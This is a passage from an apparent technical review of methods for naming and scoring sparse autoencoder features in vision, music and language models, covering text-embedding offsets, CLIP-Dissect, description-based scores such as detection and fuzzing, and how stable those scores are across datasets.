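The obvious fix is to subtract $m$ from every word embedding before comparing. In the table above, that leaves 0.25 for A and 0.10 for B, so A, the correct feature, ranks first. A full cosine also divides by the length of $t_v - m$, but for a fixed word this doesn't change the ranking.

The length of the word embedding affects the ranking when the feature is fixed and the words vary. Suppose the word-specific part is 0.15 for one name and 0.12 for another, and that after subtraction the two word embeddings have lengths 0.75 and 0.40. Dividing by these lengths gives cosines of 0.20 and 0.30, so the second name now ranks first. The subtraction that corrects the choice of feature can therefore change the choice of name, and the new name isn't necessarily better.

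*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a four-number example of how sensitive cosines are when a few large coordinates dominate. An image embedding has a cosine of 0.995 with the matching text and 0.975 with a wrong one. Deleting the first coordinate, which is much larger than the others, changes these to 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong text scores higher. Deleting the second coordinate as well restores the original order. The example removes whole coordinates rather than just the average, but in both cases the cosines change because removing a large shared component changes the lengths they divide by.

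In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested mean subtraction in a method that estimates how much an image classifier relies on a concept such as smiling. The method finds the 50 images closest to the concept's text embedding, hides the part of each image that shows the concept, and records how much the classifier's output changes. They computed the text average from a large, varied set of words separate from the concepts under study. To judge the method, they correlated its estimates with reference values from images in which they already knew where each concept was. The table shows the correlations for four image-text encoders with and without mean subtraction.

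| Encoder | CelebA (faces) | COCO-Stuff (objects and scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.525 → 0.526 | 0.274 → 0.300 |
| CLIP | 0.409 → 0.371 | 0.272 → 0.331 |
| OpenCLIP-H | 0.186 → 0.349 | 0.156 → 0.197 |
| Perception | 0.544 → 0.573 | 0.192 → 0.245 |

Subtraction helped in seven of the eight cases, greatly in one, and hurt CLIP on faces. When the researchers also made the concept vectors perpendicular to one another, subtraction helped in four cases and hurt in the other four. The theory predicts an improvement, because the method picks images for a given text, which is where the offset should do the most damage. The mixed results may come from the rest of the method, since the correlation also depends on how well the method hides each concept.

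The choice of words to average also matters. An average over bird names includes the model's representation of "bird", so subtracting it would remove that meaning along with the offset. Tokas and colleagues presumably used a varied set of words for this reason.

The repair's practical effect is hard to predict. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted their offset, a word's best feature rarely changed. This suggests that the piano example may be unusual in some models, although their offset came from images, not text.

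Matching the averages doesn't merge the image and text regions either. Sharma and Saxena found that images and text still had different distributions in 21 of 23 combinations of encoder and dataset after they subtracted the full averages from both kinds of embedding, even though a single direction accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between those averages. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, also found that the two distributions stayed well apart after the averages were aligned. A constant shift moves every word's embedding by the same amount, so it can't correct an error that differs from one concept to the next.

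### One concept, two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, looked for errors of that kind. They suspected that a model might represent baseball along one direction in pictures and another in captions, a difference they call *cross-modal feature heterogeneity*. To check, they trained two SAEs for each of four models (CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2), one on image embeddings and one on text embeddings, each with 8,192 features. They then ran matched pictures and captions from MS-COCO through both SAEs and computed the correlation between the activity of every image feature and every text feature. Two features that are regularly active on the same picture-caption pairs probably track the same concept. For each pair of features, they also computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the decoder directions.

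Features with higher correlations had smaller distances, but even among those with a correlation of at least 0.8, the distances centred clearly above zero. They would be near zero if a concept had one direction for both kinds of input. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42 (a cosine similarity of 0.58). The distance was 0.50 for a pair that tracked policemen. Larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern.

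A cosine of 0.58 is far above chance, so the text and image directions for baseball are clearly related. But the best achievable name-similarity score varies by concept. Even a perfect name for baseball may not score much higher than 0.58, while a name for another concept might reach 0.9. A low score can therefore occur because a concept's text and image directions are far apart, even if the name is right, and not only because the feature is incoherent or the right word is missing.

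Lee and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, one possible reason why some concepts might be worse aligned than others. CLIP's training rewards similarity between a picture and its caption. If each embedding is a sum of concept directions, each concept contributes to that similarity in proportion to its average squared strength. Aligning the concepts that appear often and strongly therefore raises the similarity most, and rare concepts may stay less well aligned. If this is right, name similarity would be systematically too low for rare concepts, and a fixed threshold would discard their names first.

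Co-activation is itself a proxy, which weakens the evidence. Pictures of baseball usually contain grass, a bat and a player in uniform. An image feature for the playing field would therefore correlate strongly with a text feature for "batter", but their directions should differ because they are different concepts. Using only correlations above 0.8 reduces this problem but can't remove it, since two things that nearly always appear together will pass any such test. Lee and colleagues showed that the images for their example pairs look coherent, and they acknowledge that matching by co-activation may be less accurate when pictures and captions correspond loosely.

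A practical test gives the matching some support. The features of the two SAEs were paired to maximise the total correlation, and the pairs were then used to find the right caption for a picture. Before pairing, the right caption almost never came first. Afterwards it did 16.0% of the time, against 7.1% for the best method that used a single SAE for both kinds of input. The features had been trained and paired on a different dataset, so the pairs must capture something general. Still, pairing a baseball field with a batter would also help to find captions, so the result doesn't establish that each pair tracks a single concept.

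Using one SAE for both images and text doesn't avoid the problem. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, describe "split dictionaries", in which many features are active on only one kind of input. Lee and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that training an SAE to reconstruct its inputs favors this split. If the two baseball directions differ and the SAE has enough features, it reconstructs best by giving each direction its own feature. The feature closest to the word "baseball" could then be active on captions but never on pictures.

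Dhimoïla and colleagues interpret the same phenomenon differently. They trained SAEs on image and text embeddings from six models, adding a small reward for activating the same features on a picture and its caption. Most of the resulting features were active on both images and text, and these carried nearly all the similarity between pictures and captions. A few very strong features were active on only one or the other. Removing every image-only or text-only feature almost closed the gap between the two kinds of embedding and left retrieval largely intact. On this view, shared concepts have shared directions, and the gap comes from information specific to images or to text, such as cropping in photographs or patterns of names in text.

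The disagreement is about whether the reward uncovers shared directions or creates them. Lee and colleagues prove that a strong enough reward of this kind merges two different directions into their average, which makes reconstruction worse. In the SAEs of Dhimoïla and colleagues, however, the reward was very small, and reconstruction was about as good with it as without it. In artificial data where they had made the shared directions identical, an ordinary SAE failed to recover them and an SAE trained with the reward did much better. In data where the directions differed, the reward made no difference. This suggests that an SAE can learn two directions where the model has one, and some of the distance that Lee and colleagues measured may have arisen that way. On either account, name similarity is a problem for some features because they have no good match among the words, either because their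 direction is displaced or because they track something that only images contain.

### Concepts that occupy several features

The studies so far concern embeddings and directions. Guinot and colleagues tested whether the features closest to a word are the ones active on examples of it, which is what matters most to a user. They trained SAEs on ten-second music clips embedded by two music-text models, CLAP and MuQ, and varied the average number of features active per clip from 5 to 100.

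Guinot and colleagues found that several features often passed their similarity test for a single tag, even in SAEs with very few active features per clip. They conclude that a concept usually corresponds to a *bundle* of features, whose size varies a lot between tags.

They then took the 20 most frequent tags in a collection of captioned music and chose a bundle of features for each one by cosine similarity. The number of features in a bundle matched the number normally active on a clip. Two tests followed:

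- *Overlap*: on clips with the tag, how many of the chosen features are active, and how often is at least one of them active?
- *Detection*: can a small neural network that sees only the chosen features tell which clips have the tag?

The bundles did badly on both. They overlapped weakly with the features active on tagged clips, and many clips activated none of the chosen features. A feature whose direction points towards "violin" may stay at zero when a violin plays. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen clip with the tag scores higher than a randomly chosen clip without it. AUROC can be misleading for rare concepts, but these were the most common tags. The cosine-selected features scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

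This is stronger evidence against name similarity than any based on angles, because it compares the selected features with real examples. But it tests the search for features given a word, the comparison that the text offset disturbs most. A feature could still have the right name without being among the features closest to that name. Guinot and colleagues also didn't test the cosine method with mean subtraction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure this simple correction would have removed.

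### Rebuilding the word from audio features

Their alternative is *sparse inversion*, which searches for a small group of features whose decoder directions add up to the word's embedding, whereas cosine selection scores each feature separately. Suppose the embedding points along (1, 1, 0), and three features have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and roughly (0.53, 0.53, 0.66). Their cosines with the word are 0.71, 0.71 and 0.75, so cosine selection ranks the third feature highest. But the first two add up to (1, 1, 0), while any combination that includes the third has an unwanted component along the last axis. If two features are allowed, inversion selects the first two.

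For a tag with text embedding $z_c$, the method solves

$$u^\star = \arg\min_u \; d_{\cos}\big(z_c,\, D(\Pi(u))\big) + \gamma\, \Gamma\big(\mathcal{A},\, D(\Pi(u))\big).$$

Here $u$ is a list of 4,096 adjustable numbers, one per feature. $\Pi$ is the SAE's sparsity rule, which sets all but the largest numbers to zero, and $D$ is the decoder. The first term is the cosine distance between the result and the tag. Minimising it alone can produce a vector that matches the text closely but resembles no real music, because the text embedding lies outside the audio region. The second term discourages this through $\Gamma$, the Mahalanobis distance between the result and a sample $\mathcal{A}$ of 10,000 audio embeddings, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where real audio varies little. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.0001.

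The method needs no further training because the decoder is fixed and nobody has to label any music. Solving the problem takes about 20 milliseconds per tag on an ordinary processor, while optimising through the full audio encoder would take about 20 seconds.

A last step reduces the influence of features that are active on almost everything. Guinot and colleagues multiply each feature's value by

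$$w_k = \log \frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(k) + \epsilon},$$

where $N$ is the number of clips, $\mathrm{df}(k)$ is the number on which feature $k$ is active, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Search engines use the same weighting to play down words like "the". With 10,000 clips, a feature active on all of them gets a weight of about 0, one active on 1,000 gets 2.3, and one active on 100 gets 4.6. The researchers applied the same weights to the cosine method, so they don't explain the difference between the two.

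With bundles of equal size, inversion increased the share of chosen features that were active on tagged clips by 10–70%, depending on the SAE's sparsity. The detection AUROC rose from about 50% to roughly 65–80%, though a detector at 65% is still weak. Some of the increase in that share may come from how one of the method's two versions starts the optimisation. It begins with the features active on the real clip closest to the tag's text embedding, so the chosen features are likely to be ones that real music activates. Starting there doesn't guarantee that the features distinguish clips with the tag from clips without it, so the detection result is more convincing.

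### What better features do to a search

Guinot and colleagues used the bundles to adjust searches. To add piano to a search for ambient electronic music, the method takes the features active on the original clip, increases those in the "piano" bundle, decodes the result into an embedding, and finds the nearest tracks. To remove a concept, it decreases the features in the bundle and sets any negative values to zero. The strength of the edit is adjustable.

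A good edit should bring in more tracks with the desired tag and otherwise leave the results alone. The researchers therefore measured how many of the 100 nearest tracks had the tag and what an audio classifier made of the edited embedding, and set these against the change in unrelated tags and how much the embedding still looked like audio. (They gave less weight to tags that normally occur together, so that adding electric guitar and getting more rock counted for little.)

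Both methods strengthened the concept as the edit became stronger, but inversion produced larger gains for the same amount of unwanted change. The cosine method often made its gains by moving the embedding towards the text region, which raises its similarity to the word "piano" without bringing it much closer to music that contains a piano. Name similarity therefore overstates how well such an edit works.

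The comparison shows each method near its best because the curves follow the top tenth of settings at each level of unwanted change. Some combinations of tag, bundle size and strength worked poorly even with inversion. Guinot and colleagues expect inversion to fail for concepts that are rare, abstract or only loosely connected to the audio, where the text embedding is a poor target.

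## How do activations on held-out data become a score?

Guinot and colleagues could test cosine selection against real examples because their music clips already had tags. Most data has no tags, so an activation proxy has to start with only a record of where the feature is active.

### Two lists and a statistic

Suppose a researcher runs $N$ inputs through a network and writes down one feature's activation on each. The result is a list, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$. A second list, $c = (c_1, \dots, c_N)$, gives the presence of one candidate concept in the same inputs, often as a plain 1 or 0. The score is a statistic that compares the two:

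$$\text{score} = S(a, c).$$

$S$ might be a correlation, or the share of inputs on which the lists agree. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) fits 19 methods into a single framework, with 18 statistics. The choice of statistic partly determines whether a broad or a narrow name scores higher.

When people have labelled the inputs, $c$ comes from their labels. Network Dissection, a 2017 method described in *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), used images in which annotators had marked the concepts shown at each pixel. It compared the area where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5% with the area marked for a concept. If more than 4% of the pixels covered by either area were in both, the neuron got that concept's name. Marking pixels is slow, and the method can't find a concept that nobody marked.

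Without labels, a researcher can have a second model fill in $c$ with pseudo-labels, which include that model's mistakes. Or the researcher can drop $c$ and measure how similar the inputs that activate the feature are to one another. This tests whether the feature is coherent but can't test whether a name fits it.

### CLIP as the source of labels

CLIP-Dissect has CLIP fill in the second list. It needs a vision network to study, a set of unlabelled *probing images* and a list of words, for which Oikarinen and Weng usually took the 20,000 most common in English. It has three steps:

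1. CLIP embeds every image and every word. The inner products of all the pairs form a table with one row per image and one column per word, so the column for "lighthouse" shows how well that word suits each image.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the researcher records a neuron's activation on each one, averaged over the positions in the image.
3. A similarity function compares the activations with each column of the table, and the neuron gets the word whose column matches best.

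CLIP only supplies the labels, so the network under study can be a different model. Oikarinen and Weng named neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier with no text encoder.

The result depends heavily on the similarity function. Each output neuron of ResNet-50 stands for one of 1,000 classes, so its correct name is known. With the class names as the word list and ImageNet photographs as probing images, the cosine between a neuron's activations and each word's column picked the right name for 15.9% of these neurons. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that the cosine gives too much weight to images on which the neuron is hardly active. Their preferred function, SoftWPMI (a soft version of weighted pointwise mutual information), picked the right name for 95.0% of them.

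SoftWPMI first turns each row of the table into probabilities. For image $x$, the words share a total of 1, and $p(w \mid x)$ is the share of word $w$. The score of a word is then

$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_x \log\big(1 - \pi_x\,(1 - p(w \mid x))\big) - \log p(w).$$

Here $\pi_x$ is the assumed probability that image $x$ is a true example of the neuron's concept. It is 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most, falls evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all the others. When $\pi_x$ is zero, the logarithm is zero, so only those 100 images affect the first term.

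The most active image usually counts about 15 times as much as the hundredth, although their values, 0.998 and 0.97, are close. The probabilities $p(w \mid x)$ of the 20,000 words sum to 1, so each is usually tiny. When it is, a small increase in $p(w \mid x)$ raises the score by 0.998/0.002 = 499 times that increase for the top image, and by 0.97/0.03 ≈ 32 times for the hundredth.

The last term corrects for words that suit almost any picture. $p(w)$ estimates how well the word fits the top images of neurons in general, so a word like "photo" has to fit this neuron's images better than it fits other neurons' images.

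Comparing words with pictures this way avoids much of the trouble with decoder directions, because CLIP was trained to match whole pictures with text. Converting a picture's row of similarities to probabilities cancels out how close that picture is to text in general. This method also takes into account where the neuron is active, which the cosine with a decoder direction does not.

However, the name depends on which probing images are used. If they include 100 lighthouses, a feature that responds to lighthouses and half as strongly to chimneys is still named "lighthouse", because no chimney is in the top 100. An SAE feature may also be active on fewer than 100 of the probing images. If it is active on only 40, the other 60 images in its top 100 have zero activation but still count as probable examples of its concept.

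CLIP-Dissect can name a concept that doesn't appear in the probing images. Using CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures without dogs or birds, Oikarinen and Weng still got the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. One neuron was correctly named "little blue heron" from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This helps when good probing images are scarce, but it shows that the names depend partly on CLIP's general associations between words and pictures.

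Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, used the method to score the interpretability of SAE features, with the similarity of each feature's best-matching word as its score. They also counted how many concepts from various lists appeared among the names of 65,536 features, and found 96.3% of 1,197 visual concepts and 28.0% of 20,000 common English words. They take the lower figures as a sign that the SAE lacks many concepts. It may, but a list of common words also contains near-synonyms and many words for things no photograph can show, so full coverage was not possible. The longer list produced almost five times as many distinct names from the same SAE (5,596 against 1,153).

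### Testing a description by prediction

For text, a language model can do the labelling. OpenAI researchers introduced this approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL. One model reads passages where the feature is active and writes a description of it. Then a model that sees only the description predicts where the feature will be active in other passages.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open version of this pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded SAE activations over 10 million tokens of web text. To get a description of each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens emphasised and their strength listed. They estimated that describing a million features costs $200. Testing the descriptions costs far more, and the three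 main tests differ in the scoring model's task. The costs below are their estimates for testing 100,000 features on 100 passages each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Score | The scoring model has to decide | Statistic | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | how active the feature is on every token | correlation | $3,600–18,700 |
| Detection | whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage | accuracy or AUROC | $588 |
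| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens in a passage are the active ones | accuracy or AUROC | $676 |

*Simulation* is the original test. Its statistic is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

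where a bar marks an average. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match up to scale and about 0 for unrelated numbers. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the model predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the prediction missed one of the two active tokens. Strong activations dominate this statistic, so a description can ignore the weak ones at little cost.

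Simulation scores for the GPT-2 XL neurons were mostly low. Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of 307,200 reached 0.8. They also object that a high score could reflect the scoring model's skill at spotting patterns instead of a good description.

Paulo and colleagues argue that whether a feature is active matters more than its exact strength. An SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, so a guess of "zero" or "the usual strength" captures most of the variation. They therefore treat a description as a classifier that separates active passages from inactive ones.

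### A detection test worked through

Suppose a language model has described a feature as "deadlines". The scoring model reads eight new passages and estimates the probability that the feature is active in each one. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Passage | Highest activation | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| "The form must reach us by 30 June" | 9.1 | 0.95 |
| "Rent is due on the first" | 7.4 | 0.90 |
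| "Entries close at noon on Friday" | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| "This milk goes off tomorrow" | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| "She was born on 30 June" | 0 | 0.40 |
| "The invoice lists three items" | 0 | 0.20 |
| "The train leaves from platform four" | 0 | 0.10 |
| "He painted the fence green" | 0 | 0.05 |

If a probability above 0.5 counts as "active", the model is right about seven of the eight passages, an accuracy of 87.5%. The AUROC uses the order of the probabilities instead of a cut-off. Pairing each of the four active passages with each of the four inactive ones gives 16 pairs. The active passage has the higher probability in all but one of them, where the milk passage has a lower probability than the birthday passage. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94.

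Both numbers depend on which passages are chosen. Without the milk passage, the description would get a perfect score. Replacing the birthday passage with another one about a painted fence would also have given an AUROC of 1, because the birthday is the only inactive passage that could suggest a deadline. Paulo and colleagues sampled the active passages evenly from weak to strong, but they acknowledge that how they select inactive ones needs further work.

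Fuzzing would use the same passages with some tokens marked. In the first passage, marking "30 June" might be right and marking "reach us" wrong. Fuzzing tests whether the description picks out the active words, while detection tests whether it picks out the passages. A description can pass one test and fail the other. If the feature is active on dates only when something is due, the description "dates" would do well at fuzzing, because the marked date is the correct choice, but in detection it would wrongly match the birthday passage. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason.

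They also asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, how well 81 descriptions fitted passages in which the feature was active. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was 0.32 for a score that takes much less compute, which compares the text embedding of the description with those of the passages.

### Scoring a feature without describing it

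A description can score low either because the feature tracks nothing recognisable or because the model that wrote the description failed to identify what the feature tracks. Some researchers leave out the description and measure only whether the inputs that activate the feature belong together.

For images, Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the *monosemanticity score*. A separate image encoder, DINOv2, embeds a large set of images that the SAE didn't see in training, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$. The feature's activations are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which gives $\tilde a_n$. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

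$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

Suppose a feature is active on three of 1,000 photographs: two of kettles, at 1.0 (full strength) and 0.5, and one of a bus, at 0.2.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle and kettle | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| First kettle and bus | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
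| Second kettle and bus | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to 0.50 and the weights to 0.80, so the score is 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63. A plain average of the three similarities would be 0.40. The weighting reduces the effect of the bus without removing it.

The formula printed in the preprint has a different denominator, $N(N-1)$, the number of ordered pairs of images. With 1,000 images, that would give our feature a score of about 0.000001. Pach and colleagues almost certainly used the version given here, because their text describes a weighted average and sparse features could not reach the reported scores of 0.9 and above with the printed formula.

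To test the score against human judgment, people on a crowdsourcing site were shown the most activating images of two features and asked which set was more focused on a single thing. Each of the 1,000 questions received three answers. The majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time on average. Agreement was 55.7%, near chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score therefore distinguishes very coherent features from incoherent ones, but a small difference in score is weak evidence that one feature is more coherent than another.

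A feature that is active on just two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1, even though it may only have memorised one picture. Pach and colleagues found that the best feature's score rose with dictionary size, reaching 1.00 in the largest dictionary. Tiny groups of near-duplicates could be part of the reason.

The comparison with ordinary neurons isn't entirely fair either. The best CLIP neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored 0.57 or more. But a neuron that takes both positive and negative values rarely ends up near 0 after rescaling, so nearly every pair of images gets some weight. Its score is then close to the average similarity between unrelated images, even if its 20 strongest images all show kettles.

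### Finding the odd passage out

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, applied the same idea to text. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell active examples from inactive ones, even if nobody can put the difference into words.

In the *intruder detection* test, a person or a language model sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and tries to pick out the fifth, the intruder. The four passages have their active tokens highlighted, and the intruder has random tokens highlighted. The score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing would average 20%.

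People found the intruder 64% of the time on 105 features from a small language model. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The people were the researchers themselves, who knew what SAE features tend to look like and saw several sets of passages for each feature, so outsiders might do worse.

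*Example embedding scoring* replaces the language model with a small text-embedding model. It takes one active passage $q^+$ and measures how much closer it lies to other active passages $e_i^+$ than to inactive ones $e_i^-$:

$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^-)\right).$$

It does the same for an inactive passage with the roles reversed, then computes an AUROC from the results over many samples. The table shows how well several scores correlated with people's accuracy at intruder detection.

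| Score | Needs a description? | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding, fine-tuned model | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |
| Example embedding, unmodified model | No | 0.42 |

The unmodified embedding model did poorly, as it had in Paulo and Belrose's 2025 preprint, where the correlation was 0.48 on 56 features. They suspected that such a model doesn't account for the highlighting and compares whole passages instead of the active words. Fine-tuning fixed most of this, but the training examples came from features that had already scored above 0.7 on fuzzing and detection. The embedding model may therefore have learned the kind of similarity that scores well on fuzzing, and its scores do correlate more strongly with fuzzing scores (0.87) than with human judgments.

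The two new methods, which leave out the description, agreed with people about as well as fuzzing did. Leaving it out does remove one source of error, and the embedding version is fast enough for very large dictionaries.

### What the strongest activations leave out

The quickest way to get an impression of a feature is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Those inputs are also the easiest to understand. In the intruder test, people were right 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations, compared with 64% overall.

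This affects both halves of automated interpretability. When Paulo and colleagues wrote descriptions from only the strongest examples, the descriptions were short and specific. They worked well for ruling out inactive passages but missed many of the weaker activations. Descriptions written from a wider sample covered more activations, but some were too broad to be useful. The wider samples still gave better average scores for both fuzzing and detection.

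That difference is visible only if the test includes weak activations. A researcher who writes "deadlines" from the top ten passages and tests it on the next ten will never see the milk. The usual test set for simulation mixes the strongest passages with random ones. A feature is at zero in nearly every random passage, so the set contains few moderate activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports that both this kind of sampling and scoring only the most activating inputs fail its basic checks.

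For many features, the weakest activating examples look noticeably different from the strongest. Paulo and Belrose tested this with a variant of the intruder task in which the feature is active in all five passages, but one passage comes from a different tenth of the activation range. If strength made no difference to meaning, a judge could do no better than guessing, which finds the intruder 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time.

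In the reverse task, with four weak examples and one strong one, the model was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong example shows the pattern so clearly that it looks like the one that belongs. Whatever the reason, the results don't fit the simple picture of a feature as a measure of how much of one quality is present, because then the two tasks should be about equally hard.

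### What holding data out protects against

Testing on held-out data helps catch descriptions that fit only the examples they were written from. If all 40 passages about deadlines happen to come from university websites, a language model might write "university admissions". The mistake would show when the feature also activated on new passages about rent and competition deadlines. Held-out data also helps catch features that respond to a quirk of a few training inputs.

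Researchers don't always score features on text held out from SAE training. Paulo and Belrose took their passages from the text they had trained the SAEs on. They had no written description to overfit, but a feature that had memorised a few similar passages would have looked coherent. For written descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the passages came from the SAE's own training dataset.

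If the held-out data comes from splitting one collection in two, both halves share the collection's biases. If striped birds always stand in reeds in that collection, a feature for reeds can still be mistaken for a feature for stripes. Holding out data protects against chance patterns in a small sample, but only data from another source can reveal a pattern that runs through the whole collection.

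The number of held-out inputs on which a feature is active doesn't show what those inputs have in common. A feature that is active on thousands of new inputs hasn't just memorised a few old ones, but that isn't enough to conclude that it means something. Even a unit with random weights and no offset would be active on roughly half of all inputs if the activations were centred on zero.

A feature can be meaningful even if it is never active in the held-out data. In one dictionary of about 131,000 features, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens of web text that Paulo and colleagues used. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active. The rest of the 15% presumably respond to something that the web text didn't contain.

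### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a feature's apparent meaning can depend on where the text comes from. The researchers read the ten sentences that most activated each neuron they studied in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

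Any one of these collections would have supported a confident description, and new sentences from the same collection might well have confirmed it. Across four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Two annotators who didn't know how the sentences had been selected both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. They also both found one in 82% of the top-ten sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, so a clear pattern in the top sentences wasn't evidence that the neuron was special.

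Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's space. Each collection occupies its own region, distinct enough that a simple linear classifier can usually identify which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be near each other and have something in common. In another collection, the sentences furthest along the same direction tend to form a different group of similar sentences.

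Some words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's direction in more than one dataset, as expected of a general concept, while others did so in only one. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

### Do SAE features have the same problem?

Researchers train SAE features to be more specific than BERT's neurons. The most direct recent evidence on SAEs comes from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time, such as the text collection or the random draw of active examples. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score when the procedure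 changes, while a value near 0 means that a feature's score in one run is almost useless for predicting its score in the next.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
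| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

(Each cell gives Pythia first, then Apertus.)

Rewording a description hardly changed its simulation or detection score. Changing the text collection changed the scores of individual features almost completely, but the averages stayed fairly steady, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have missed the change. On Pythia, the average detection score was between 0.66 and 0.69 in all four collections.

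A new draw from the same collection (second row) disrupted simulation scores about as much as a new collection did (top row). Those scores may therefore be too noisy to show any effect of the source, and the top row may not be another case of Bolukbasi's illusion. Detection scores on Apertus were even more consistent across collections than across draws, which is hard to explain and suggests that the estimates are rough.

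Scores can legitimately differ between sources, because a feature for computer code should score differently on GitHub than on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that this can't explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text. When features were scored by simulation, the ten best on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than chance would predict. But this comparison is coarse, because with about 250 features, two unrelated top tens share only 0.4 features on average.

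Small samples probably account for much of the noise. Each collection contained 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), whereas Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million. Requiring ten active examples per feature would have excluded about half of the Apertus features. Larger samples should reduce this noise, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

Fuzzing was the least stable score when the description changed, yet it agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. Both findings can be true if fuzzing works well with a hundred examples but badly with a few. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring with several random draws before comparing features or SAEs, and treating the scores with caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. The correlations for all three scores were below 0.5 on both models.

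## Which scores favour names that are too broad or too narrow?

Scoring a feature on more inputs makes its score steadier, but the wrong name can still score highest. For example, a feature active on dogs and cats should be called "pet". "Animal" would be too broad, because it also covers bears, and "dog" too narrow. Several common statistics give one of these wrong names about the same score as the right one, however much data the researcher collects.

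Oikarinen, Yan and Weng studied this problem in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. All 19 scoring methods in their framework compare a list of activations with a list of concept labels, so the methods can differ only in the statistic, the source of the labels, the unit that gets a label (a whole input, a pixel or a token) and the choice of inputs. This let the researchers change the statistic while holding the other three fixed.

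### Recall and precision of a name

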